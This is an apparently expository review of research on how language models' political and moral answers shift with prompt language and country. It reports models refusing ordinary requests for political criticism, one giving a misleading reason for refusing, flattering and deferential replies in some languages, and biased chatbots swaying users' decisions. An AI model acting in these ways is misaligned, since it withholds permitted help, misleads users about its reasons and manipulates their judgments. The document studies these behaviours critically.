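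The researchers tested the effect of word choice by comparing prompts with interchangeable words, such as "about" and "regarding". Swapping these words moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. A new translation would have to move the neutral point considerably more than a synonym does to explain the whole language effect, but it could explain a good part of it. An automatic check also flagged 29 of the 225 translated words for stances such as "supporting" and "opposing" as possibly having the wrong polarity, and the researchers had not finished reviewing these by hand. A second, independent translation would help separate the effect of the language from the effect of the translation's wording.

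### Evidence that opinions carry over

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found much more stability. They asked models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Of 15 models, they kept the six that passed at least half of the tests for stable answers, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. The models' overall left-right position did not differ significantly between English and any of the other languages, but they were more supportive of environmental protection in German, Spanish and Italian.

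Similar answers could mean that a model has one set of opinions for all five languages, or five separate sets that happen to agree. To find out, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5, another small model, to prefer left-wing or right-wing answers, using statements from party manifestos in English only. The answers moved in all five languages, whereas only the English answers should have moved if the opinions were separate. Few differences between languages remained, the largest being on welfare spending after Llama's right-wing training.

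This is strong evidence that political opinions can transfer between languages, because the researchers changed the models' opinions in one language and found that their opinions in the others changed too. The study covers two small models and five European languages with plenty of training text, so the result may not extend to Thai or Swahili. It also suggests that a developer who wants a model to reflect German opinion in German and Italian opinion in Italian can't train each language separately.

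Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, also report only marginal differences between languages. They gave four models, including GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 72B, neutral descriptions of 109 historical events, along with two countries' accounts of each event. The models chose one account, both or neither, in English and in machine translations into Russian, French and Chinese.

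The detailed results are less uniform than that summary. For the 14 events involving the United States and China, GPT-4o mini chose the American account 11 times in English and 8 times in Chinese, while Qwen, a Chinese model, chose it 4 times in English and 7 times in Chinese. A difference of three events out of 14 could easily be noise, and because the two models shifted in opposite directions, it is hard to argue that Chinese text makes every model favour the Chinese government's view.

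### Language-specific answers on some questions

A model can be consistent on one political question and not on another. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) showed this in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, using professional survey translations in eight European languages. They started with more than 30 open models and kept the seven most consistent, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They varied the order of the answers and the formatting for each of 24 questions, which made 5,760 prompts per model.

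They measured how much knowing the language reduces uncertainty about the answer:

I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L)

H(R) is the uncertainty about the response, measured in bits, and H(R | L) is the uncertainty that remains once the language is known. Suppose a model always agrees in four languages and always disagrees in the other four. Its answer is equally likely to be either one if the language is unknown, and certain if the language is known, so I(R; L) is 1 bit. If the model agrees half the time in every language, knowing the language doesn't help predict the answer, and I(R; L) is 0. The measure therefore distinguishes a model whose answers depend on the language from one whose answers vary just as much within each language.

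The average was 0.56 bits for whether people need a job to develop their talents and 0.43 for whether children have a duty to care for sick parents. It was only 0.12 for whether employers should favour men over women when jobs are scarce, an idea that all seven models rejected in all eight languages. The models also mostly agreed that same-sex couples make equally good parents and that taxes should go towards preventing pollution.

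Labat and colleagues suggest that models give uniform answers about discrimination and harm because developers train them to avoid both, and that developers do not target views on work and family duty in the same way. They did not test this directly. If they are right, testing a model only on heated topics such as sexism would overstate its consistency on ordinary questions of social policy.

### Why some studies find large effects

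The studies partly disagree because they measure different things. A continuous score like the neutral point can detect shifts that a count of verdicts misses because they leave the usual answer unchanged. With 74,000 texts, such a score can detect shifts too small for most readers to notice.

Averaging over topics can also hide differences. Weeber and colleagues found no overall effect of language but a clear effect on questions about the environment, which fits the finding that language matters mainly in combination with the topic. If a model were further left on welfare and further right on policing in French, an overall left-right score would miss both differences.

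Results also depend on which models are tested. Weeber and colleagues excluded nine models for unstable answers, and models easily swayed by wording may also be swayed by language. The Swiss study kept such models, so its results range from near-perfect consistency to 50%. The questions differ as well, since Catalan independence divides people largely along language lines and most statements in a European voting guide do not.

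In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire, in 14 languages and with 11 versions of the instructions. All seven models' positions differed significantly between languages, though statistical significance can be misleading. English answers were strongly left-wing and libertarian, while those in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian were often nearer the centre or on the authoritarian right.

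The smaller Aya Expanse model's social positions differed significantly in 28 of the 91 language pairs, and the larger model's in 53, even though the larger model's positions were closer together. The larger model's answers probably varied less with the instructions, so even a small gap between languages was significant. The number of significant differences therefore shows how reliably a model's answers differ, but not how far apart they are.

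### Steering a model in several languages

Gurgurov and colleagues also tried to change a model's position without retraining it. While a model processes a question, its attention heads, the parts that pass information between words, produce patterns of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the average activations for two opposing political classes and subtracted one from the other:

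v = average activation for one side − average activation for the other side

Shifting the model's activations in the direction of v as it answers pushes its answers towards the first side, and the opposite shift pushes them towards the second. They report that this moved the models' answers on the Political Compass Test in all five languages they tried (English, French, Romanian, Slovenian and Turkish).

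This shows that a developer can change political answers in several languages, as the training did in English. Making the answers agree is harder, because shifting them by the same amount in every language would leave the gaps between them. Since the differences in *Clash of Languages* depend on the topic, a developer would probably need a separate adjustment for each language and topic. They would also have to choose which position the answers should share. If a model supports Stockholm's congestion charge in English and opposes it in Swedish, steering can make it take either position in both languages, but can't determine which position has the better argument.

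## Comparisons with surveys of human values

If a model judges divorce more harshly in Arabic than in Swedish, the difference may reflect views common among speakers of those languages, or it may be an accident of training and translation. *One Model, Many Morals* investigated this by comparing model judgments with a small set of labels from native speakers. Other researchers use national surveys, which cover far more people and countries.

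### What the surveys measure

The World Values Survey, an academic project that began in 1981, questions representative samples of people in about 120 countries and territories. Its latest completed round ran from 2017 to 2022. The European Values Study includes many of the same questions in Europe, and researchers often merge the two datasets. In one group of questions, people rate whether actions such as divorce, taking a bribe or avoiding a fare on public transport can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

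Researchers give a model the same survey questions that people answered and score its answers in two main ways. A distance measures how many points the model is from a country's average. A correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures whether the model's answers rise and fall with people's. The two can give different results, because a model that is two points more permissive than the country's average on every question still has a perfect correlation.

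Language is a poor proxy for country in these comparisons, because many countries share one. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) lists the languages of the survey interviews. All interviews were in Spanish in twelve countries and territories, including Argentina and Venezuela, and in Arabic in seven, including Morocco and Iraq. Most interviews in Britain, Kenya, Nigeria and Singapore were in English.

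### Answers that vary in the wrong way

Vicario and colleagues gave 13 of the questions about justifiable actions to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, in the languages of the surveys. They asked each question ten times per language and averaged the answers. Where a country used several languages, they weighted the answers by each language's share of interviews, so the Swiss score is 70% German, 25% French and 5% Italian. They then calculated how far apart each pair of countries is, once from people's answers and once from the model's:

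distance between countries a and b = √( average over the questions of (answer in a − answer in b)² )

The model's answers differed substantially between languages, but not in the same way that people's answers differed between countries. This invented example, with one question and three countries, each with its own language, shows how both can be true.

| Country | People's average | Model's answer in that language |
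|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 7 |

The model is clearly sensitive to language, since its answers vary by up to 2 points across languages. But A and C are 6 points apart in the survey and only 1 point apart in the model's answers. The model's answers are also in the wrong order, and their correlation with the survey is −0.5. They differ from the survey by 2 points in A and 5 points in C, although the model gives no language special treatment.

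The model's answers matched survey responses best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Gaps between Western countries and the rest of the world were smaller in the model's answers than in the survey, mainly because its answers on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex stayed near Western averages in every language. The paper's results section describes the model as more restrictive than people outside the West, but the discussion and the formula in the appendix imply that it is more permissive. The second reading is more likely because Western respondents are more accepting on these topics.

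The model's answers condemned tax cheating, bribery and fare dodging almost absolutely in every language, and more strictly than people do. Its answers on political violence, which people in nearly all countries reject, were more permissive than people's and varied more between countries.

Some of the convergence comes from the method. The model has one set of answers per language, so Mexico and Peru get identical scores, and Kenya ends up close to Britain because 86% of its score comes from the English answers. This makes the overall loss of diversity look larger than it is, but it doesn't explain why the model's answers stay near Western averages in languages that no Western country uses.

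### Closer to Germans than to Indians

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) found much the same in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, which tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, between November 2024 and April 2025. They used 63 survey items in 11 languages, each paired with one country, and had native speakers correct the translations. They also told the models to answer as a human. Without that instruction, GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure as very important and sometimes as not at all important, with the explanation that an AI doesn't need leisure.

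Whatever language the models answered in, their answers were closest to those of people in Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. In Hindi, their answers had a correlation of 0.25 with Indians' answers and 0.67 with Germans' answers. In Chinese, the correlations were 0.38 with Chinese respondents and 0.81 with Germans.

The models' answers varied between countries nearly as much as people's do, but on different questions. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté measure this variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the justifiability of abortion, it was 0.45 among people and 0.07 among models prompted in different languages. For homosexuality, the figures were 0.59 and 0.10. The models' answers varied more than people's on some questions where countries largely agree, such as which qualities children should learn at home.

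Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, reached a more hopeful result for two small languages. They had nine models from Google, OpenAI and the research institute AI2 imagine surveying random people on a topic, in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese, rather than give their own opinions. The score leaves out neutral answers, so if seven imagined people are in favour, one is against and two are neutral, it is 7/8, or 0.875. They compared these scores with the share of real people in favour.

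In English and Portuguese, all nine models were closer to American opinion than to opinion in the other countries where people speak those languages. In Danish, only one model was closer to American than to local opinion, and in Dutch none was. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that a language spoken mainly in one country gives a model a more uniform set of values to learn from.

A simpler explanation, at least for Dutch, is that models may lean towards Dutch values in every language, and so match Dutch opinion in Dutch without adapting. A fairer test would check whether a model matches Dutch opinion better in Dutch than in English. Japanese or Korean would also be a harder test than two north-western European languages.

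Better language skills did not reliably bring models closer to local opinion either. Google's Gemma models matched local opinion more closely as their scores on language tests rose. For OpenAI's models, better scores made no significant difference in Danish and Dutch and were associated with a worse match in English and Portuguese.

### Breakfast and childcare

Models' answers seem to vary more with language on daily habits than on values. The ELOQUENT lab, a shared exercise in which research teams run the same questions on different models, tested this in 2025 with 18 questions about values and daily life. Karlgren, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview and Joint Report of the Robustness and Consistency Task* that the models recommended much the same values for raising children in every language, most often honesty, respect and responsibility. But their breakfasts included *viili*,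 a fermented milk product, in Finnish and beans in Spanish.

One question came from a lawyer whose husband wanted her to stay at home with the children. Of the answers, 94% suggested that she be flexible, for example by working part-time, and few suggested that he share the housework. None mentioned public childcare or parental leave, although several models answered in Nordic languages and these are among the most relevant facts about the setting in Sweden or Finland. Local details such as *viili* at breakfast are therefore weak evidence that a model has adapted its advice.

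Four teams took part, with 35 combinations of model, language and prompt. Karlgren and colleagues say they need more data before drawing systematic conclusions.

Newer models still change their answers with the language. In an informal test of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026, both generally rated homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion lower in Arabic than in other languages, and religion higher, as one would expect from Arab public opinion. But both rated homosexuality relatively highly in Chinese, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to answer at all in Hindi. The test did not compare the ratings with survey data, so it can't show whether newer models match local opinion any better.

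### Telling the model which country to answer for

A user can also name the country instead of relying on the language. Tao, Viberg and colleagues tested this in English on OpenAI models in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), which they later updated to include GPT-4o. They told each model to answer ten survey questions as an average person, and then as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories.

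Answers to the ten questions place a country on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which political scientists use to summarise the surveys. One axis runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and well-being. The other runs from traditional to secular values. The table shows how far GPT-4o's answers were from each country's position on the map.

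| Country | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of all 107 | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Naming the country brought the answers closer to that country's values in 71% of cases with GPT-4o and 81% with GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o's answers for Finland had little room to improve, because its default answers were already closer to Finland than to any other country. Still, they moved 2.43 units away when it was told to answer as a Finn, which should not have happened if the model accurately represented Finnish opinion. Perhaps it exaggerated the views it associated with Finns.

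Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared the effects of naming a country in the prompt and writing the prompt in its language. For each question, they correlated the models' answers with people's answers across countries. The average correlation for the World Values Survey questions was 0.23 when only the language changed, 0.38 when the prompt was in the local language and named the country, and 0.44 when it named the country in English. When the prompt named the country, using the local language instead of English slightly lowered the correlation, although it brought the prompt closer to the wording that local people had answered.

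Naming the country did not always shift the models away from their default answers. This table shows how closely their answers matched those of local people and those of Germans.

| Country | Local language only: local people | Local language only: Germans | Named in English: local people | Named in English: Germans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Iran | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
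| China | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| India | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

Only for Egypt did the models end up closer to local people than to Germans. For India, naming the country didn't help at all.

Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country can also produce caricature. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was prompted to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, its answer was leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama 3.1's answers as a Russian sometimes began with "Comrade". Such a model might get the average Russian answer roughly right and still describe a person few Russians would recognise.

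More elaborate prompts help somewhat. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used software that automatically searches for better prompts, and tested it on open models. With GPT-OSS 120B, the answers moved closer to survey results for many African, Asian and Latin American countries, but the answers for some countries still matched poorly, and the benefit depended on the model.

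### Noise in the measurements

A position on a cultural map looks precise, but small changes to the prompt can move it. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave the same ten questions to 12 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all in English. They repeated the questions and reworded the instructions, then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

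ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over rewordings) / spread between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations (42%). For GPT-4o, it was above 1 on six of the ten questions. Making the instructions friendlier or more combative moved Mistral 7B, the most sensitive model, by 2.4 units on the map, and Qwen2.5 3B, the least sensitive, by at most 0.11. By comparison, naming the country in the study by Tao and colleagues moved GPT-4o an average of 0.85 units closer to that country's position.

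The denominator of the 42% figure is the spread between models, not between countries, so the ratio rises when the models agree. The figure means that one round of questions often can't distinguish two models, but the same questions may still distinguish a model from the average Jordanian. Every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, including the Chinese ones, fell in the self-expression half of the map, so the general Western lean seems reliable even if the exact coordinates are not.

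Refusals are harder to deal with. Llama 3.1 8B would not answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic, would not answer the one on national pride. These are among the questions on which countries differ most. As in the Swiss referendum study, refusals can also depend on the language. Tests with CIVICS, a 2024 collection of statements in five languages on subjects such as immigration and gay rights, had already shown that models declined to respond more often in English. When models do answer, their answers may not be typical of the survey's respondents. The Argument, an online magazine, reports that models often declined to say whether transgender people should be treated like anyone else, but typically agreed strongly when they did answer, whereas only 12% of people in the survey agreed strongly.

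### What a survey average can support

A survey average, like a moral foundations questionnaire, describes what people believe but doesn't show that they are right. GPT-4o mini was stricter about bribery than the public in most countries, so matching public opinion there more closely would mean tolerating bribery more, which few people would consider an improvement.

An average also hides disagreement within a country. If half the population answers 1 and half answers 9, the average is 5, and a model that answers 5 matches it even though nobody in the country gave that answer. Rystrøm and colleagues partly avoid this by comparing the share of people in favour. In their survey data, close to 40% of Americans oppose abortion, compared with about 8% of Danes, so treating the majority view as the national view leaves out a much larger share of Americans than of Danes.

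The survey questions themselves are not quite the same in every language. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that the item on "having casual sex" refers in German to frequently changing partners and in Arabic to sex outside marriage. Part of the measured gap between Germans and Egyptians may therefore come from this difference in wording.

Surveys are most defensible as a check on a policy argument's claims about what people value. If a model writes that most residents of a country put economic security ahead of self-expression, survey data can support or contradict that premise. Surveys are less useful for checking the conclusion, which also depends on local facts, and they can't determine whether an adviser should follow local opinion.

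## Observation of deployed chatbots and official use

Chatbot companies usually give the model hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, and block some requests. They may also let it search the web. Most of the experiments so far left these features out, and the researchers wrote the questions themselves. A model that supports Stockholm's congestion charge in such a test might look up last week's traffic figures or decline to take sides when people use it in a chatbot.

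Observing the product captures all of this, along with what real users ask for, but it gives researchers less control. People who write in Arabic may want different things from people who write in English, and a company can change its chatbot in the middle of a study. Only one of the studies below analysed real conversations. The others compromised by sending test questions to consumer chatbots or to the models behind them.

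### State media in the training text

Controlled tests give conflicting results on how much language affects a model's politics, and they rarely show what causes a difference. Waight, Yang and colleagues propose a cause in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, May 2026). They argue that a government that controls the press also shapes much of the text in its country's language, and that models trained on that text describe the government more favourably in that language. They tested the steps of this explanation separately, mostly with evidence from China.

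| Question | Finding | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does training text include state media? | 3.1 million Chinese documents (1.64%) in CulturaX, an open dataset, matched it, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia | Descriptive |
| Have commercial models learned it? | Given the first half of distinctive state-media phrases, they completed 3–10%, at least as often as for general web text | Descriptive |
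| Does such text change a model's answers? | After extra training on 6,400 documents, Llama 2 13B gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons with the original model | Causal, for one small model |
| Do commercial models answer differently in Chinese and English? | Human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons | Causal for the effect of language, but not for the reason behind it |
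| Does the pattern hold elsewhere? | Across 37 countries, answers in the local language favoured the government more where the press was less free | Correlational |

The training experiment provides the strongest evidence. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original Llama model said yes. After the extra training, it said China is a democracy. The training also shifted answers in other languages, especially those with similar writing systems. This partly agrees with Weeber and colleagues' finding that political opinions carry over between languages, although the shift was larger in Chinese than in English.

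In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the same researchers warn that recently added documents influence a model more than older ones. The experiment therefore shows that state media can shift a model's answers, but not how much it shifted ChatGPT's or Claude's. Measuring that would require retraining a commercial model without the state media, which outsiders can't do.

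The comparison between countries is harder to interpret. Countries with little press freedom may also have less text online, or more formal conventions for writing about leaders. The study uses the English answer as its baseline, but much of the English text about Turkmenistan presumably comes from foreigners, so a more favourable answer in another language isn't necessarily less accurate. The explanation is persuasive for China, where several kinds of evidence support it, but more tentative for the other countries. The researchers have no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence the models.

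The team first tested commercial models in 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, reports that the pattern remained when they repeated the work on newer models. Across 38 countries, lower press freedom went with more pro-government answers (a correlation of −0.89), and every newer model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable of nine models in both languages, so measuring only the gap between its Chinese and English answers would miss much of its lean.

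### Favourable answers and false ones

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested whether chatbots including ChatGPT, Grok, Claude and Copilot repeat false claims that favour Beijing. They did so in 33% of their Mandarin answers and 24% of their English ones, according to Linkiesta's *Quando i chatbot parlano cinese, la propaganda passa più facilmente* (2026). These rates count only false claims, but a chatbot can also describe a government favourably without saying anything false.

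Other tests were more reassuring. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did better than search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, report that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier studies suggested, and question it more than half the time when they do present it. They attribute the higher earlier estimates mainly to tests of a few models with few questions.

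### Criticism of kings and presidents

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) varied the country but not the language. The Board is an independent body, funded by Meta through a trust, that rules on what Meta's platforms should allow. In March 2026, it sent requests in English from Australia to ten models from six companies.

The requests concerned five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place, the Board chose four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. It asked each model seven questions about each target, five times each, and collected 13,524 answers.

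Two of the questions were requests for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 34% of these requests when they concerned the restrictive places and 14% when they concerned the permissive ones. The Board's report gives both rates for eight of the models.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
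| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Every request was in English, so language can't explain the gap. The state-media study's comparison of Chinese and English kept the country the same and changed the language. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, explains this difference correctly but attributes the refusals to "Anthropic's chatbot", whereas the Board tested the underlying models. The Board used its own one-line system prompt, switched off the cloud providers' content filters, and states that the study does not simulate what users of chatbot apps experience.

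The country did not significantly affect how often models refused some other requests. For both groups of places, models declined to give an opinion of a leader or government 41% of the time and refused over 90% of requests to justify or depict violence. The size of the effect on critical material is also uncertain: the odds of refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals) were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 27, after allowing for differences between models, places and targets.

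Speech laws don't explain all the refusals either. Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests for critical material about it, compared with 7.5% for the other places with permissive speech laws. For Claude Opus 4.1, the rates were 82.5% and 47.5%. These Claude figures are consistent with the Board's overall refusal rates, but its Taiwan figures for the other models match those rates only if the labels for the Google and DeepSeek models, and for the two OpenAI models, have been mixed up.

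The Board worries that someone organising a protest in Brisbane against the Saudi government might get less help from a model. The Board's flyer request tested a slightly different case, because it began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned. A model could reasonably infer that the user was in Bangkok and might go to prison for handing out the flyer. That risk is relevant, so a warning would be warranted adaptation. Refusing altogether is harder to justify, especially for a limerick, since that request mentioned no protest.

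Some refusals also fail Hare's test of treating like cases alike. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer about Turkey's president on the grounds that its rule covered "any political figure, regardless of country", but it made all five requested flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. The Board points out that a model's stated reason is not a reliable account of why it refused, but a user who believed this one would be misled.

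When models did answer the opinion questions, they were more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government than against a permissive one. Of the 232 answers that said this about restrictive governments, 57% mentioned risk in their explanations, compared with 12% of the 145 about permissive governments. This looks more like concern for the user's safety than approval of the government, but it also confuses whether a protest is dangerous with whether there are good reasons for it. A policy argument would make the same mistake if it treated the danger of objecting to a law as a reason to support the law.

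DeepSeek-V3.2 showed political favour more clearly. It favoured the authorities in all 60 of its answers to the opinion questions about China, which were in English.

### A warmer manner in Arabic

In July 2026, several news outlets reported that Claude is warmer and more polite in Arabic. Their source was Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, which analysed 309,815 real conversations in 20 languages with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. In each conversation, the user asked for something without a single right answer, such as advice about a job.

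Claude itself marked whether each of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in the replies in each conversation. The researchers then looked for values that tended to appear together and reduced the list to four scales, including one from warmth to rigour and another from deference to caution. Because people may bring different problems to Claude in different languages, the researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

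Claude's replies were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas. They were most rigorous in English and Russian, where Claude more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Arabic replies were also the most deferential and the briefest.

*Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (Tran, 2026) presents this mainly as a difference in tone. According to its subheading, Claude in Arabic was warmer than "other language models", but Anthropic compared Claude only with itself.

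The study found a change in Claude's manner but didn't test whether its recommendations changed. The two are hard to separate completely, because an answer that praises the user's idea and leaves a false premise uncorrected is worse advice than one that corrects it, even if both reach the same conclusion. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality.

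The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed. Claude may also label conversations inconsistently across languages. For example, it could count conventional politeness in Arabic as warmth, although an Arabic speaker would hardly notice it. Anthropic doesn't yet know what causes the differences in expressed values or how many of them users would want.

### The Iran war in English and Persian

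In March 2026, soon after the US and Israel went to war with Iran, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested four consumer chatbots. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight questions in English and Persian about the war and antisemitism, subjects on which an answer can be wrong. ADL's *Lost in Translation* reports that every chatbot was less willing to identify and reject antisemitism when asked in Persian than in English.

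Gemini, for example, called "Jewlike" an antisemitic term in English. In Persian, where the equivalent word is a common insult, it mostly treated the question as one about foreign policy. The ADL suggests that Persian training text contains such language more often than criticism of it. This resembles the explanation in the state-media study, except that here the training text reflects everyday usage as well as government control.

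Other differences concerned facts and sourcing rather than values. When asked whether Americans were dying for Israel in the war, Gemini cited American casualties in English, but in Persian it described a hypothetical future conflict, although the war had already started. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links and its Persian answers none. The ADL doesn't know why. The chatbots may have searched the web less often for Persian questions, a fault that testing the models without web search would miss.

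The ADL mostly gives examples and rarely counts how often each problem occurred. It used Gemini to translate the Persian answers into English before analysing them, and a native speaker checked only 20, so some of the softer wording could come from the translation. The number of answers is also unclear, because the ADL reports 800 but eight questions asked ten times in two languages on four chatbots would produce 640. These problems matter less for the missing links and outdated facts, which are easy to recognise even in a poor translation.

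### Models in government offices

At least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse public comments on proposed rules, according to Spangher and colleagues. Their benchmark showed that models miss many of the points commenters make. AI appeals to agencies because a proposal can draw so many comments. One 2017 proposal on internet regulation drew about 25 million, many of them from organised campaigns.

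A tool that sorts public comments can affect which objections officials answer. Suppose 10,000 people write that a new charge is too expensive, and one bus driver writes that the last bus leaves before the night shift ends. A tool that files both under "cost" loses the only local information that officials might not have known.

A tool that works at one agency may not work at another. Spangher and colleagues trained their own program to match comments with rules and official responses. Before a language model checked its output, the program had F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.81 at four agencies, including the aviation regulator, and below 0.1 at six others, including the Food and Drug Administration. Those six had at most 25 true matches each to test on, so their scores are rough, but an agency would still be unwise to rely on another agency's results.

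Drafting carries a different risk, because a model may supply the premises itself. An invented citation in an official document is a serious error, but it would be wrong in any country, and a reader can find it by looking for the source. That check would not reveal an argument that doesn't fit its jurisdiction, like the leaflet that correctly quotes Stockholm's figures to people in Gothenburg.

An investigator trying to find such an argument in an official text and trace it to a model would need to know which passages the model wrote and check their premises against local facts. Investigators usually can't tell who wrote what from the published text alone. If an office kept its prompts and first drafts, such errors would be much easier to trace, and the office could see whether its staff had corrected them.

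## How AI advice affects people, and whether it should vary

People who ask a chatbot for advice are less able to judge its influence than an office that keeps its prompts and drafts and can check afterwards what a model contributed to a decision. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, found that ChatGPT at the time gave contradictory moral advice but still swayed users, even when they knew the advice came from a chatbot. They also found that users underestimated how much it had swayed them.

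Ikeda (2024) followed this up in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, with two studies of 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice affected both moral and non-moral decisions about as much as an expert's did. It had less effect on decisions based on negative emotions, and none when it recommended taking a small reward immediately.

### Dividing a city's money

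In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to imagine being a mayor with money left to spend. Each person divided the money among four areas, discussed the split with a chatbot and divided it again. The chatbot was GPT-3.5 Turbo, now long outdated, with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

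People moved towards the chatbot's political leaning even when it differed from their party's. The table shows the largest average changes, in percentage points of the budget.

| Area | Democrats with a conservative chatbot | Republicans with a liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

The figures compare each person's budget before and after the conversation, and the change of −1.8 could be due to chance. Four of the eight shifts also differed significantly from those of people who talked to the neutral chatbot: education and veterans for the Democrats, and education and public safety for the Republicans. Noticing the bias did not protect people from it. People who said they knew more about AI shifted slightly less, but that is only a correlation.

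Moving 5% or 6% of a budget is a lot for a short conversation, but Fisher and colleagues measured the change immediately afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether it lasted. The task also invited people to take advice, and 48% of them asked the chatbot for its opinion.

### From moral dilemmas to policy

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether the effect lasts. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to argue from moral rules and another to argue from consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

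In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to a better result overall, and in the other half it doesn't. If R is the share of acts that a person rejects, the standard method for separating the two kinds of moral thinking, from Conway and Gawronski (2013), calculates:

U = R(harm doesn't pay) − R(harm pays)

D = R(harm pays) / (1 − U)

U measures attention to consequences, and D measures rejection of harm regardless of its consequences. If someone rejects nine of the ten harmful acts that do more harm than good and six of the ten that do more good than harm, their U is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and their D is 0.6 / (1 − 0.3) = 0.86.

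Each chatbot strengthened the kind of thinking it argued for. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on D and 0.98 on U. A gap of 0.90 means the average person in the rule-based group scored higher than about 82% of the other group. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73, so more than half of each remained. People judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some of the lasting difference may come from people remembering and repeating their earlier answers.

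In the second experiment, 274 Americans either discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or judged them alone. They then rated 11 proposed policies from 1 to 7, although the chatbots had not been told to discuss policy. The table shows the researchers' statistical model's estimates of how much the rule-based chatbot lowered support by raising people's D scores.

| Proposed policy | Agreement | Intention to vote for it |
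|---|---|---|
| Free choice on abortion | −0.52 | −0.50 |
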